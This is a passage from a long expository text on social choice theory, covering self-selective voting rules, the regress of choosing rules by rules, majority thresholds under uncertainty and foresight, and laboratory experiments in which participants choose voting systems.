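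Most other attempts since 1949 had failed, and Shepsle attributes this partly to uncertainty. A revised rule will apply to every later bill, and many senators could expect to be in the minority on some issue they cared about. Even if they knew that most of them would gain from a revision, they might reject it if they did not know which of them would. Breaking a rule on one occasion involves much less uncertainty because the majority already knows what it wants to pass. Shepsle's account therefore suggests that a majority that can foresee the result in a particular case may break a rule that it would be reluctant to revise for all future cases.

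### Rules that would choose themselves

Another way to answer Riker would be to find a self-selective rule, one that would win if people used it to choose among rules, so they would have no reason to replace it. Koray's theorem, which leaves only dictatorships, has three conditions and applies to voting rules that choose a single winner from rankings without ties.

- The rule is neutral. It treats the options alike, so if every voter swaps a and b in their ranking and a was winning, b now wins. Neutrality also allows a group to apply the same rule to a list of candidates or to a list of rules.
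- The rule is unanimous. If every voter ranks the same option first, that option wins.
- The rule is universally self-selective. It chooses itself for every number of options, every set of rankings, and every finite list of neutral rules that includes it. The voters rank the rules by the winners they would produce.

Voters are indifferent between rules that elect the same candidate, but Koray needs strict rankings, so these ties must be broken. A rule meets the third condition if it chooses itself under at least one way of breaking them. Koray and Slinko point out that requiring it to choose itself under every way of breaking them would make the idea useless. If all the rules elect the same candidate, any ranking of the rules is a permissible way to break the ties, so only a rule that ignored the votes could always choose itself.

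With three or more options, a neutral and unanimous rule is universally self-selective if and only if it always elects the first choice of one particular voter. Without the unanimity condition, a rule that always elects one particular voter's last choice would also qualify.

The main idea of the proof is to compare a rule f that elects a with a neutral rival that elects another option b. Voters who prefer a to b rank f above the rival, and the others do the reverse. A neutral rule depends only on the pattern of rankings, not on the names of the options, so if f chooses itself over the rival, it must also choose a over b when those are the only two options. Since b could be any other option, the winner under f must beat each of the others in a two-way contest decided by f.

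No rule that decides two-way contests by majority can always choose itself over a neutral rival. Suppose three voters rank the options a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b. If the rule elects a, the second and third voters prefer c. The dictatorship of the third voter is a neutral rule that elects c. In a vote between the two rules, both of these voters choose the dictatorship, and the original rule loses 2 to 1. The same argument applies if the rule elects b or c, with the first or second voter as dictator.

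To cover rules that weigh voters unequally, Koray showed that universal self-selectivity is equivalent to two conditions. The rule never elects an option if everyone prefers some other one, and removing losing options never changes the winner. Kenneth Arrow's theorem shows that similar conditions on a group's ranking of the options leave only a dictator. Koray also proved that, for neutral and unanimous rules, universal self-selectivity is equivalent to the second condition together with strategy-proofness, which means that no voter can gain by misreporting a ranking. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that only dictatorships are strategy-proof when there are at least three possible winners.

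The second voter's choice seems odd because few people would hand all decisions to a neighbor to get a second choice instead of a third, but the test assumes that voters care only about the decision in front of them. Koray and Slinko also object to the list of rivals. A rule has to beat "most ridiculous rules that no society will ever contemplate using", and the original proof relied on inefficient ones. They let the society's constitution exclude some rivals. If only efficient rules may compete, a second kind of rule survives alongside dictatorship. It elects the option on the Pareto frontier that a designated voter likes least. They defend this rule because its choice is always efficient, depends on everyone's opinion and gives nobody an unfair advantage. Even if they are right, the designated voter could foresee the results and would have an obvious reason to object.

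Other attempts to weaken the test have had mixed results. According to *Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules*, the theorem still holds when the only rivals are rules that respond just to voters' first choices, but not when voters' preferences are single-peaked. Preferences are single-peaked when the options lie along a line, such as left to right, and each voter likes options less the further they are from a favorite point. *Selection closedness and scoring correspondences* (2024) instead tests families of rules, where each rule must choose some member of its family but not necessarily itself. Apart from the family of all neutral rules, the only families that pass consist entirely of dictatorships and their opposites. A still weaker version of the test admits families built from many scoring methods, which award points for each place in a voter's ranking.

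### Keeping or replacing a rule in a referendum

Koray's test lets any number of rules compete at once. Most countries that vote on their voting system choose between the existing one and a single alternative, and a rule might pass the test more easily against one rival at a time. *Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* examines whether this is so, starting from the five-voter example in which a majority switches from plurality to the Borda count.

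In the first set of rankings, three voters rank the options x-y-z-w and two rank them y-z-w-x. In the second set, the five rankings are x-y-w-z, x-y-z-w, y-w-z-x, z-y-w-x and w-y-z-x. The Borda count gives four points for a first place, three for a second, two for a third and one for a fourth.

| | x | y | z | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set: first places | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| First set: Borda points | 14 | 17 | 12 | 7 |
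| Second set: first places | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second set: Borda points | 11 | 16 | 11 | 12 |

Plurality elects x and Borda elects y in both sets. With only two choices on the ballot, both methods are equivalent to majority vote. Three voters prefer x in the first set, so Borda fails the test by electing plurality. Three prefer y in the second set, so plurality fails by electing Borda.

Koray's theorem also applies to head-to-head contests. A neutral rule that beats each rival head-to-head also beats every finite list of rivals, so dictatorships are the only unanimous neutral rules that pass this test. The proof sketched above indicates why, since it compared f with one rival at a time.

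The second result is more encouraging. It concerns sets of rankings with a strong Condorcet winner, an option that more than half of all voters prefer to each other option taken separately. If the test considers only these sets, the Condorcet rule, which elects that winner, is the only rule that is neutral, unanimous, self-selective and anonymous, meaning that it treats all voters alike. If a rival rule elects anything else, more than half of the voters prefer the Condorcet rule's choice, so they also prefer the Condorcet rule. In the example, this rule elects x in the first set and y in the second, and would survive a referendum against plurality or Borda in both.

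Among the three towns sharing a reservoir, plan B is a strong Condorcet winner. Middle and South prefer it to plan A, and North and Middle prefer it to plan C. If the towns voted on the rules in pairs, the Nash rule, which selects plan B, would defeat both the utilitarian and maximin rules. North would know in advance that it would lose. The Condorcet rule is stable because a majority already prefers its outcome, so choosing a rule this way amounts to choosing the plan by majority vote. This method fails in the three-policy case from the previous section, where majorities cycle. It also fails for two parties on a Pareto frontier, because a majority of two requires both, and they never agree on which of two efficient outcomes is better.

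All of these results assume that voters know one another's rankings. Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson study a related kind of stability for voters who know only how likely they are to favor a reform.

### Which rule chooses the rule that chooses the rule?

A group that votes on its voting rule needs a rule for that vote, another rule for choosing that one, and so on. If people care only about final outcomes, they can stop the regress at the first level where every rule would lead to the same outcome, because it no longer matters which one they use.

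Suppose 14 voters choose among a, b and c, and the available rules are plurality, the Borda count and anti-plurality, which elects the candidate with the fewest last places. Ten voters rank the candidates in the order a, b, c, and four rank them b, c, a. Plurality and Borda elect a. Anti-plurality elects b, whom nobody ranks last.

The voters rank the three rules. The ten who prefer a to b put plurality and Borda above anti-plurality, and the other four put anti-plurality first. All of them are indifferent between plurality and Borda and may list those two in either order. Suppose four of the ten put plurality first, the other six put Borda first, and the remaining four voters put plurality second. Then plurality elects Borda, by 6 votes to 4 and 4, while Borda and anti-plurality both elect plurality. No rule chooses itself, but plurality and Borda both elect a, so the outcome is a whichever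 rule is used to choose the rule, and a further vote on rules would not change it.

Most voters in this case preferred the candidate whom two of the rules elected. If most voters instead prefer the third rule's candidate, the process can take another step. Suppose 60 of 100 voters prefer the anti-plurality winner to the candidate whom plurality and Borda elect, and voters divide about evenly in how they order plurality and Borda. When the voters choose among the rules, plurality and Borda both select anti-plurality, while anti-plurality selects plurality or Borda. Two of the three second-level rules now lead to the majority's candidate, so the vote at the third level can proceed as in the 14-voter case.

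The regress does not end this way if the three rules elect three different candidates. Voters then rank the rules exactly as they rank the candidates, so a neutral rule that elected candidate a will elect itself. The same happens at every higher level, and the group is deadlocked. In Koray and Slinko's 19-voter example, each of the four methods would choose itself.

How often deadlock occurs depends on the distribution of preferences. Two models are common in voting theory. Under impartial culture, each voter independently has an equal chance of holding any of the possible rankings. Under impartial anonymous culture, every way of dividing the electorate among the rankings is equally likely. For plurality, Borda and anti-plurality with three candidates, as the number of voters grows very large:

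| | Impartial culture | Impartial anonymous culture |
|---|---|---|
| The regress can converge on one outcome | 98.2% | 98.8% |
| Deadlock | 1.8% | 1.2% |

The figures are so high partly because the rules often elect the same candidate. Under impartial culture, at least two of the three rules elect different candidates in about 46.5% of cases. Deadlock therefore occurs in roughly 4% of those cases.

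The result extends to many other sets of three scoring rules. Let a first place be worth 1 point, a last place 0 and a second place s, with a different value of s for each rule, and call the values s₁ > s₂ > s₃. The regress can converge in almost every case without a deadlock if either s₃ ≥ 1/2 or

s₂ ≤ (1 + s₃)/(2 − s₃).

Plurality, Borda and anti-plurality have second-place values of 0, 1/2 and 1, so they barely satisfy the second condition. In small groups too, these three rules either deadlock or converge when there are three candidates, an odd number of voters, and a particular voter assigned to break ties for each rule.

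"Can converge" means only that some way of ordering the equivalent rules leads to agreement. A different ordering might lead to a different outcome. If we also assume that voters value a tied result at the average of their utilities for the tied candidates, the final outcome is unique for plurality, Borda and anti-plurality in a very large electorate.

Convergence removes the dispute over rules without relying on uncertainty. Every available rule will lead to the same result, so the losing side has no better one to ask for. This would be useful to a committee choosing among similar voting methods. However, the probabilities depend on preferences drawn at random, whereas in many real disputes each side has its own favored outcome and rule. The utilitarian, Nash and maximin rules always select themselves, apart from ties, so whenever they lead to three different outcomes, they produce the deadlock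 that is rare among scoring rules.

### People who care about the procedure

The theorems about self-selection leave out procedural preferences. Grofman and Uhlaner include these in what they call meta-preferences, which are preferences about how a group makes decisions. Other examples are preferences for wide agreement, avoiding uncertainty, quick and simple decisions, taking turns at getting one's way, civility, and being seen as a certain kind of person, such as one who keeps commitments. Grofman and Uhlaner propose that meta-preferences help explain why people accept results even when a majority would prefer something else.

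To make this argument, Grofman and Uhlaner separate six meanings of stability that they think others had confused. Riker's argument is mainly about whether majority preferences cycle and whether new issues can upset an existing choice. Grofman and Uhlaner are more interested in whether people accept an announced result as binding and whether they accept the basic rules of the game. People can do both even when majority preferences cycle. The two authors suggest that instability in preferences may even help to keep outcomes stable, because anyone who reopens a settled question might end up with something worse than the status quo.

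One of their examples comes close to being evidence of procedural preferences. In 1975 Australia's governor-general, Sir John Kerr, used his formal authority to dismiss Gough Whitlam's Labour government. According to Grofman and Uhlaner, even opponents of Whitlam who wanted the government to fall thought this violation of accepted norms was unfair. They disliked a procedure that had given them what they wanted, as people with procedural preferences would. But they objected after the dismissal and gave up nothing by doing so, so their disapproval is only weak evidence of whether they would have given up the result to uphold the norm.

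Grofman and Uhlaner's list makes testing harder in one respect, because they offer a self-interested explanation for most items. A person may respect a fair procedure because overturning one decision would damage arrangements that will be useful later, or keep a commitment in order to be trusted next time. These are induced preferences with a longer time horizon. They would weaken if the person could also foresee all the later decisions, whereas a preference for a procedure for its own sake would not.

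To test for a procedural preference, an experimenter has to separate the rule from its effects. The experimenter could first find out how each participant values the possible outcomes, then tell everyone exactly what each rule would produce. If two rules would give every participant the same payoffs, induced preferences predict indifference, so a consistent choice of one rule is evidence of a procedural preference. Everyone's payoffs should be the same under both rules, not just the chooser's, because a person may accept a loss if they like how an outcome treats other people. The experimenter could then gradually lower all the payoffs under the popular rule. The point at which people abandon it would measure how much of their payoffs they would give up to keep it.

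The self-interested reasons need separate controls. The group should meet only once, so that no one can benefit from preserving a norm or a reputation. The ballots should be secret, and the rules should take equally long to use. To test the claim about stability, some groups could choose a rule while others were assigned the same rule, with the same results. Both could then replace it by majority vote at no cost. If procedural preferences stabilize rules, the groups that chose their rule should keep it more often, even when a majority would gain from a change. Laboratory experiments can do much of this, but the long life of a real constitution can't settle the question, because supermajority requirements, fear of sanctions and uncertainty would also make it last longer.

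Grofman and Uhlaner doubted that meta-preferences would add much when everyone has perfect information. In that case, they wrote, an analyst could treat features of the procedure as further attributes of each outcome and apply standard choice theory. They expected meta-preferences to matter more when people learn one another's views in the course of deciding. The objection therefore has limited force when parties can fully foresee results. For example, a party that values a fair procedure at two units of utility will accept a fair rule that gives it an outcome one unit worse, but will still oppose one that gives it an outcome ten units worse.

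Procedural preferences also complicate the regress, because even a group that agrees completely about procedures cannot always derive a consistent ranking of outcomes from that agreement. Suppose everyone prefers the Borda count to plurality and plurality to dictatorship, purely as procedures, and that in a given election Borda and the dictator would choose x while plurality would choose y. If the group's ranking of outcomes has to match its ranking of rules, the first preference puts x above y and the second puts y above x.

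One proposal is to ask people which properties they want in a voting rule instead of which rule they prefer. *Ranking alternatives from opinions on criteria* (Suzuki, Moretti and Aleandri, 2025) develops two such methods, which Nurmi had suggested informally. In its example, three voters rank six criteria, such as electing the Condorcet winner if there is one or never letting extra support hurt a winning candidate. One method gives each criterion points based on these rankings, then scores seven voting rules by adding up the points for the criteria each one meets. Copeland and Kemeny tie for first with 54 points, while plurality gets 42 and Borda 41. The other method goes through the criteria from most to least popular, eliminating rules that fail, and also selects Copeland and Kemeny.

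A voter who can foresee the results might try to game such a vote by ranking the criteria according to the winner they lead to. In this example, no ranking by the third voter could have changed the result, because Copeland and Kemeny meet five of the six criteria and the other two voters put little weight on the sixth. The list of criteria is easier to exploit. If it contained only the last three, plurality and Borda would meet all of them and take first place under both methods. People who know which candidate each rule would elect therefore have a reason to argue about which criteria to include.

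## Choosing rules when results are only partly foreseeable

When voters know what every rule would decide, choosing a rule is mostly the same as choosing an outcome. But many rules govern decisions that nobody can list yet, so the people choosing them have only a rough idea of how they will fare. Buchanan and his co-authors thought this uncertainty was the best reason to settle rules before making particular decisions.

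### Why uncertainty might bring interests together

In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, Buchanan and Tullock ask how many members of a group should have to agree before it can act. A person choosing this threshold weighs the harm from decisions that go against their wishes and the time and effort needed to reach agreement. The harm falls as the threshold rises and reaches zero at unanimity, because nobody consents to being harmed. The time and effort climb steeply near unanimity, where each member can hold out for most of the gain. The best threshold minimizes the sum of the two. A person may want near-unanimity for decisions that change property rights, but a lower threshold will do for fire safety or mosquito control.

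People with different interests would normally add up these costs differently, but Buchanan and Tullock expect them to do it in much the same way if they cannot tell which side of later issues they will be on. They compare such people to players discussing the rules of a game before a round begins, when none of them knows which rule will help them.

Brennan and Buchanan give the example of a requirement to balance the budget. If it covered only one year, it would mean little, because everyone would judge it by that year's budget. If it covered every future budget, it would be much harder to say who would gain. People who design rules can therefore create some of the uncertainty themselves by making the rules broader and longer-lasting. Brennan and Buchanan conclude that the scope for agreement on rules is "necessarily wider" than the scope for agreement on outcomes. "Necessarily" is too strong,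 because the scope is wider only if people are actually uncertain about who will gain.

The argument works only if the rule covers many decisions, so that gains on some can offset losses on others, and the parties' positions shift from one decision to the next. The rule must also be hard to repeal, or a party could back whichever rule would let it win the current dispute and then drop it.

A party with a stable, predictable position is never uncertain in the way the argument requires. Suppose North, one of the three towns sharing a reservoir, gains most from plan A every year because it has the most farmland. A 30-year rule will then favor North every year or hurt it every year, and North knows which. The rule's permanence makes agreement harder in this case because it raises the stakes without making the winner any less certain. Buchanan and Tullock conceded this about permanent coalitions,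 but replied that coalitions tend to be temporary as long as people can move between groups, even in a very diverse society. So how widely the argument applies depends on how much people move between groups, which varies by society and issue.

### Voting on the size of a majority

Between complete ignorance and complete foresight, a voter may know how likely she is to want change without knowing what the proposals will be. Barberà and Jackson (2000), in *Choosing How to Choose*, built a model of this situation. A group of n voters will decide between the status quo and some change, and the change passes if at least s of them vote for it. Voter i will favor the change with probability pᵢ, independently of the others. Each voter gets a utility of 1 if the decision goes her way and 0 if it does not. Her expected utility from threshold s is therefore

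Uᵢ(s) = pᵢ × Pr(at least s − 1 others favor change) + (1 − pᵢ) × Pr(at most s − 1 others favor change).

Raising the threshold from k to k + 1 affects the outcome only if exactly k voters favor the change. So to choose between the two thresholds, the voter can consider whether she would more likely be a supporter or an opponent in that case. When k is small, she is probably an opponent and wants the change to fail. As k grows, she becomes more likely to be a supporter. Her favorite threshold is the smallest k at which she is more likely than not to be among the supporters. Her preferences are single-peaked around it, apart from a possible tie between two neighboring thresholds at the top.

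For example, suppose four of ten voters each favor a change with probability 0.01 and the other six with probability 0.99. If exactly three people favor a change, they almost certainly belong to the group of six, and each member of that group has slightly less than an even chance of being one of them. If four people favor it, each member's chance rises to nearly two-thirds. So the six want a threshold of four. By the same reasoning, the other four voters want a threshold of eight.

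A voter's position relative to the others determines her favorite threshold. If all ten voters had a 1% chance of favoring change, each would want simple majority rule, even though each would probably oppose the change. Whenever k of the ten favor a change, each voter has a k in 10 chance of being among them, so she is more likely to be on the larger side. Schmitz and Tröger (2010) studied a wider class of cases in which voters are equally uncertain about what they will want and how strongly. Majority voting was often the best rule for all of them, but in some cases where voters' preferences were correlated, another rule was better for everyone.

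Barberà and Jackson call a threshold self-stable if a vote held under it would never replace it with another threshold. That is, s is self-stable if fewer than s voters prefer s′ to s, for every other threshold s′. This condition is easier to satisfy than Koray's test, because the existing rule only has to avoid defeat. In the ten-voter group, thresholds of seven and eight are self-stable, since the six voters who want a lower threshold are too few to get it. Simple majority is not self-stable, because the same six voters could lower the threshold to four. A threshold of four is not self-stable either, because the four cautious voters could raise it again.

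Some groups have no self-stable threshold at all. In an example from *Choosing How to Choose*, voters 1, 2 and 3 each favor change with probability 1/2, voter 4 with probability 3/8 and voter 5 with probability 3/16. The first three want a threshold of two, voter 4 wants three and voter 5 wants four. Every threshold then loses to a neighboring one:

| Current threshold | Replacement | Voters who want the replacement | Votes needed |
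|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | All five | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 and 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1, 2 and 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | All five | 5 |

Majority rule is unstable here, but the voters who would change it gain very little. When the group lowers the threshold from three to two, voters 1, 2 and 3 each raise their chance of getting their way by 1/512, or about 0.2 percentage points. Voter 4 loses about 11 points and voter 5 about 25. If amending the rule took even a little effort, majority rule would probably survive.

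Barberà and Jackson also show that fewer than half of possible societies lack a self-stable threshold, in the sense that if a society lacks one, the society with every pᵢ replaced by 1 − pᵢ has one. A self-stable threshold always exists if a society has only two types of voter or rules out thresholds below a simple majority.

### A separate rule for amendments

Groups can also use one rule for ordinary decisions and another for changing that rule. Let (s, S) be a constitution in which ordinary changes need s votes and changes to s need S votes. It is self-stable if no replacement for s has the support of S voters. Simple majority for ordinary decisions with unanimity for amendments is self-stable in every society. Simple majority gives the voters the highest total expected utility, so any other threshold leaves someone worse off or everyone indifferent and cannot win unanimous support. The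 threshold favored by the median voter is also self-stable if amendments need at least a simple majority.

More familiar arrangements, such as a two-thirds requirement for amendments, can fail to protect majority rule. *Choosing How to Choose* includes a society of 16 voters, 11 of whom favor change with probability 0.99 and five with probability 0.01. All 11 would like to lower the threshold for change below a simple majority, and they make up more than two-thirds of the voters, so they could pass the amendment.

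California had the reverse arrangement, an amendment rule weaker than the ordinary one. School bonds needed two-thirds of the vote, but a ballot proposition could change that requirement with a simple majority. In 2000, Proposition 39 lowered the requirement to 55% with 53.4% of the vote, less than the new threshold.

A strong amendment rule doesn't help if a majority can get around it. Gafni (2025), in *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions*, argues that whoever controls ordinary decisions usually also controls budgets, appointments and emergency powers, and can use them to make the amendment rule ineffective. Simple majorities in the US House and Senate have set aside written procedures. Gafni mainly studies blockchain organizations, which seldom have a separate amendment rule.

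Majority rule is also stable because Barberà and Jackson compare it only with rules that count every vote equally. Suppose five voters each independently have an even chance of favoring any proposal. Under majority rule, a voter gets her way if at least two of the other four agree with her, which happens about 69% of the time. If voters 1, 2 and 3 decided everything by majority among themselves, each of them would get her way 75% of the time. These three have enough votes to adopt this rule, even though none of the five voters can foresee the later proposals.

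The three can foresee who will gain, even when future issues are uncertain, because the rule names them. This supports Brennan and Buchanan's emphasis on general rules. Azrieli and Kim (2016), in *On the self-(in)stability of weighted majority rules*, found that when voters may have different weights, only a few rules of a very particular form are self-stable. Gafni uses a different model and reaches a similar class, the weighted rules in which no winning coalition needs more than two members. Gafni also proves that among rules that respect unanimity and never count extra support against a proposal, only a dictatorship maintains itself. This result assumes that each voter is equally likely to be for or against each proposal, and that indifferent voters may side with a replacement.

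Voters who think ahead might stop before that point. Once voters 1, 2 and 3 have excluded the others, voters 1 and 2 could switch to a rule that requires only their consent. Each would still get her way 75% of the time, while voter 3 would drop to 50%. If voter 3 fears this, she may prefer the original 69%. Gafni treats such caution as another source of stability, since a coalition may keep a rule if changing it would lead to a second change that hurts the coalition.

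### Before, during and after voters learn what they want

Barberà and Jackson's voters choose the rule before they know their own preferences, at what economists call the ex ante stage. *Stable constitutions* (Jeong and Kim, 2023) compares this with two later stages. At the interim stage each voter knows her own preference, and at the ex post stage everyone knows everyone's. Comparing the three stages shows what happens to a constitution as voters can foresee more.

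For threshold rules, one can work out directly what happens at the ex post stage. Suppose x of the n voters favor a proposal, and everyone knows it. If x is at least s, the proposal passes, and its n − x opponents would like to raise the threshold above x. They can do so if n − x is at least S. If x is less than s, the proposal fails, and its supporters would like to lower the threshold to x, which they can do if x is at least S. A constitution therefore survives every possible division of opinion if

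S ≥ s and S > n − s,

and not otherwise. If ordinary decisions need at least a simple majority, this means that amending the rule must be at least as hard as passing a proposal.

Foresight can make a rule more stable. In the society of five voters that had no self-stable threshold, using simple majority both to decide proposals and to change the rule is stable once the voters know what they want. The three or more voters on the larger side already get the outcome they want, and the others lack the votes to change the rule. Barberà and Jackson concluded from similar reasoning that a vote on the rule has no consequences after voters learn their preferences. Their conclusion requires a threshold above half. If two votes out of five were enough to pass a proposal or change the rule, three voters could pass a proposal and the other two could then raise the threshold to block it.

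Foresight can also undermine a rule. Suppose a society of 100 requires 67 votes for ordinary changes and 51 for amendments, and the median voter's favorite threshold is 67. This constitution is self-stable ex ante. But if 60 voters know they all favor a proposal, they can lower the threshold and then pass the proposal.

Jeong and Kim found that exactly the same constitutions are stable at the interim stage, when each voter knows only her own preferences, as ex post, when voters also know one another's. A possible reason can be seen in a group of five that decides everything by simple majority, where a strategic voter favors a proposal and is deciding whether to vote for a lower threshold. Her vote matters only if exactly two others vote for the lower threshold. If those two also favor the proposal, it has three supporters and will pass under the existing rule, so she gains nothing from the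 lower threshold. She can therefore infer what she needs to know about the others by assuming that her vote matters.

These results concern yes-or-no decisions, where people who know which side they favor form only two camps. When a group chooses among several outcomes, a majority may be unstable even if its members know what they want.

### How much foresight agreement can survive

In the comparison of the utilitarian, Nash and maximin rules with three parties and three policies, the utilitarian rule gives parties 1, 2 and 3 payoffs of 12, 2 and 4, the Nash rule gives them 6, 7 and 3.5, and the maximin rule gives them 4, 5 and 6. With full foresight, the parties no longer agree on a rule, and majority preferences over the three rules form a cycle.

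Let q measure foresight. Each party gives credence q + (1 − q)/3 to having its true role and (1 − q)/3 to having each of the others. At q = 0 every party thinks all three roles equally likely, and at q = 1 it knows its role. If the parties are risk-neutral, party i's expected payoff from rule r is

q × uᵢ(r) + (1 − q) × m(r),

where uᵢ(r) is the payoff in its true role and m(r) is the average over the three roles. The averages are 6 for the utilitarian rule, 5.5 for Nash and 5 for maximin.

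At q = 0 only the averages count, so everyone ranks the utilitarian rule first, Nash second and maximin third. A party changes its mind about two rules when its own loss from the rule with the higher average outweighs the advantage in the average. If the difference in the averages is d and the party's own loss is L, the two balance when qL = (1 − q)d, so

q = d/(d + L).

Party 1 never changes its mind, because in its true role it also does best under the utilitarian rule and worst under maximin. Party 2 would lose 5 by having the utilitarian rule instead of Nash, and the difference in the averages is 0.5, so it switches to Nash at q = 0.5/5.5 = 1/11. Party 3 would lose 2 by having the utilitarian rule instead of maximin, and the averages differ by 1, so it switches to maximin at q = 1/3. The other comparisons work in the same way:

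| Comparison | Party 1 | Party 2 | Party 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers utilitarian to Nash | Always | Below 1/11 | Always |
| Prefers utilitarian to maximin | Always | Below 1/4 | Below 1/3 |
| Prefers Nash to maximin | Always | Always | Below 1/6 |

All three parties favor the utilitarian rule when q is below 1/11. Between 1/11 and 1/3, party 2 prefers Nash, but parties 1 and 3 still prefer the utilitarian rule to both rivals, so it wins any pairwise vote. Above 1/3, parties 2 and 3 prefer maximin to the utilitarian rule, and the cycle returns.

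Unanimity breaks down at q = 1/11, when party 2's credence in its true role is only 13/33, or about 39%, compared with 33% at q = 0. Majority rule stops producing a clear winner at q = 1/3, when each party's credence in its true role is 5/9, or about 56%. Party 1 could know its role for certain without disturbing the agreement, whereas giving party 2 a little information about its role would end it.

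The same example shows how many decisions a rule must cover for Buchanan's argument to work. Suppose the parties will use the rule for T decisions with the same payoff table. They know their roles in the first decision, and chance assigns roles afresh for each later decision. A share 1/T of what they care about is then predictable, which has the same effect as q = 1/T. Party 2, for example, loses 5 in the first decision by accepting the utilitarian rule over Nash and expects to gain 0.5 in each later one, so it needs more than ten later decisions to come out ahead. All three parties favor the utilitarian rule if it will cover at least 12 decisions, and it wins every pairwise vote if it will cover at least four.

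The number is larger if roles tend to last. Let the series of decisions go on indefinitely, with each one counting 95% as much as the one before, and let r be the chance that the parties keep their roles from one decision to the next instead of drawing new ones. The predictable share is then

q = 0.05/(1 − 0.95r).

If chance reassigns the roles every time, q is 5% and the parties agree. If the parties have an even chance of keeping their roles each time, q is about 9.5%, which is just enough for party 2 to stop agreeing. If they have a 90% chance of keeping them, q is about 34% and the cycle returns. Weak protection against repeal has a similar effect. If roles change every time but the rule has a one in ten chance of repeal after each decision, later decisions count for less and q rises to about 14.5%.

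Even at q = 0, the parties agree only if they have the same attitude to risk. A very cautious chooser, who looks only at the worst payoff under each rule, would choose maximin. Brennan and Buchanan expect people facing real uncertainty to avoid potentially disastrous results. Their example is a rule that picks one citizen at random to decide who goes to prison and for how long. Almost everyone would reject this rule, even though everyone would have the same chance of being picked.

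The payoffs are utilities, which already reflect each party's attitude to risk, but this does not by itself mean that a chooser should simply average them. Party 2's utilities describe how party 2 feels about gambles over outcomes, not how someone should feel about a gamble in which they might turn out to be party 2. The average also depends on how the chooser compares the parties' scales. If choosers count each party's best payoff as 1, while the rules still select the same three policies as before, Nash has the highest average at q = 0. Party 3 then switches from Nash to maximin once q passes 1/36.

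The dispute over risk is easier to settle than the original one. Suppose each chooser ranks the rules by the p-mean of the three payoffs, with a lower p for a more cautious chooser. At q = 0, the least cautious choosers favor the utilitarian rule, the most cautious favor maximin, and those in between favor Nash. No chooser ranks Nash last, so their preferences are single-peaked and pairwise votes cannot cycle. The rule favored by the middle chooser wins. But this requires the parties to report their attitudes to risk sincerely, and if party 3 suspects what its role is, it has a reason to recommend caution.

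## Laboratory experiments on rule choice with and without foresight

Economists and political scientists can test in a laboratory whether foresight changes the rules people choose, because they control when each participant learns his or her position.

In five of the experiments below, the computer picks one participant at random and applies that person's choice of rule to the whole group. Nobody can gain by misreporting a preference, so the choices are good evidence of what each person wants. They are only indirect evidence about whether a group could settle on a rule, because participants don't have to reach agreement.

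### Voting systems for an assembly of representatives

Weber (2014), in *Choosing Voting Systems behind the Veil of Ignorance*, studied assemblies to which each group sends one representative, as countries do in the Council of the European Union. Scholars disagree about how much power larger groups should have, and measure power in two main ways. The Banzhaf index counts the winning coalitions that would lose without a given group. Penrose's square root rule makes this index proportional to the square root of the group's size. The Shapley–Shubik index counts how often a group turns a losing coalition into a winning one when the groups join in every possible order. A rival principle makes this index proportional to the group's size.

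Weber's 223 participants, mostly undergraduates in Amsterdam, were not told about these theories. Each made 18 choices between two voting systems, shown on screen as lists of the coalitions that could pass a proposal. In one case, four groups had 19, 15, 3 and 3 members. Under the square-root system, the largest group could pass a proposal with the help of any two others. Under the proportional system, a proposal passed if and only if both large groups supported it. Weber also included a comparison system that followed no recognized principle.

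At the end, the computer put participants into groups, gave each of them a preference for or against a proposal, and applied a system that one participant had chosen. Participants whose preference matched the outcome earned €12.50 on top of a fixed €12. When choosing a system, 108 participants did not know which group they would join and 115 did. In about half of the sessions in each condition, the computer drew a separate preference for each person, and in the others, all members of a group shared the same preference.

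With separate preferences, the three systems gave someone behind the veil almost the same chance of success (54.1%, 54.2% and 54.0% in the four-group case). Participants therefore had almost no financial reason to favor any system, yet they picked the proportional system over the square-root one in about 63% of direct comparisons. This is some evidence of a procedural preference, though a slightly strange one, because the proportional system in the four-group case left the two small groups with no influence. Their members would get their way half the time, by luck, while members of the large groups would do so about 55% of the time. Participants either did not notice this or thought it reasonable for groups containing 34 of the 40 people to decide everything.

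When group members shared a preference, the proportional system was the most efficient of the three in all six sets of groups. Participants picked it over the square-root system about 62% of the time, no more often than when it had no such advantage. Across the 18 choices, systems with higher expected payoffs were generally more popular, with a correlation of 0.76, but much of this reflects the general popularity of the proportional system. After Weber subtracted the choices people made when payoffs were equal, the correlation fell to 0.19, not significantly different from zero. It rose to 0.66 without the 81 participants, over a third of the sample, who said they had chosen more or less at random. Many participants therefore probably found the diagrams hard to interpret.

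Participants who knew their group mostly chose the system that favored it. In one case, the groups had 17, 15, 7, 5 and 5 members. Members of a five-person group would get their way 65.7% of the time under the unprincipled comparison system, 59.4% under the square-root system and 53.2% under the proportional one. People who knew they would be in this group preferred the systems in that order. People in the largest group chose the comparison system much less often than the other two systems. Weber compared the choices of people who knew their group with those of people who did not, and the difference was significant in 10 of 12 comparisons after correction for multiple tests.

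### Plurality against approval voting

Weber's participants could see which coalitions would win, but those in *Choosing an Electoral Rule* (Bol, Blais and colleagues, 2023) had to learn about the rules by using them. The researchers treated the choice of an electoral rule as a choice of bargaining procedure for a large group. They ran 12 sessions of 21 people each in Britain and France, with 252 participants in total. Each person in a session held a different position on a line from 0 to 20, and five candidates stood at 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20. Voters earned nine points minus their distance from the winner, but never less than zero.

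Participants in each session voted in four elections under plurality and four under approval voting, in which people may vote for as many candidates as they like and the candidate with the most votes wins. They then saw a summary of how often each candidate had won under each rule. Finally, they chose a rule for each of two more elections, one choice after learning their new position and the other before learning it.

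The two rules had similar results. The centrist candidate won 64% of the 96 practice elections, and the candidates at 0 and 20 never won. Approval voting spread the winnings a little more widely, with an average of 19.0 people earning something over four elections, compared with 17.6 under plurality. The average total was 15 points under both rules, so someone who did not know their position had no financial reason to favor either.

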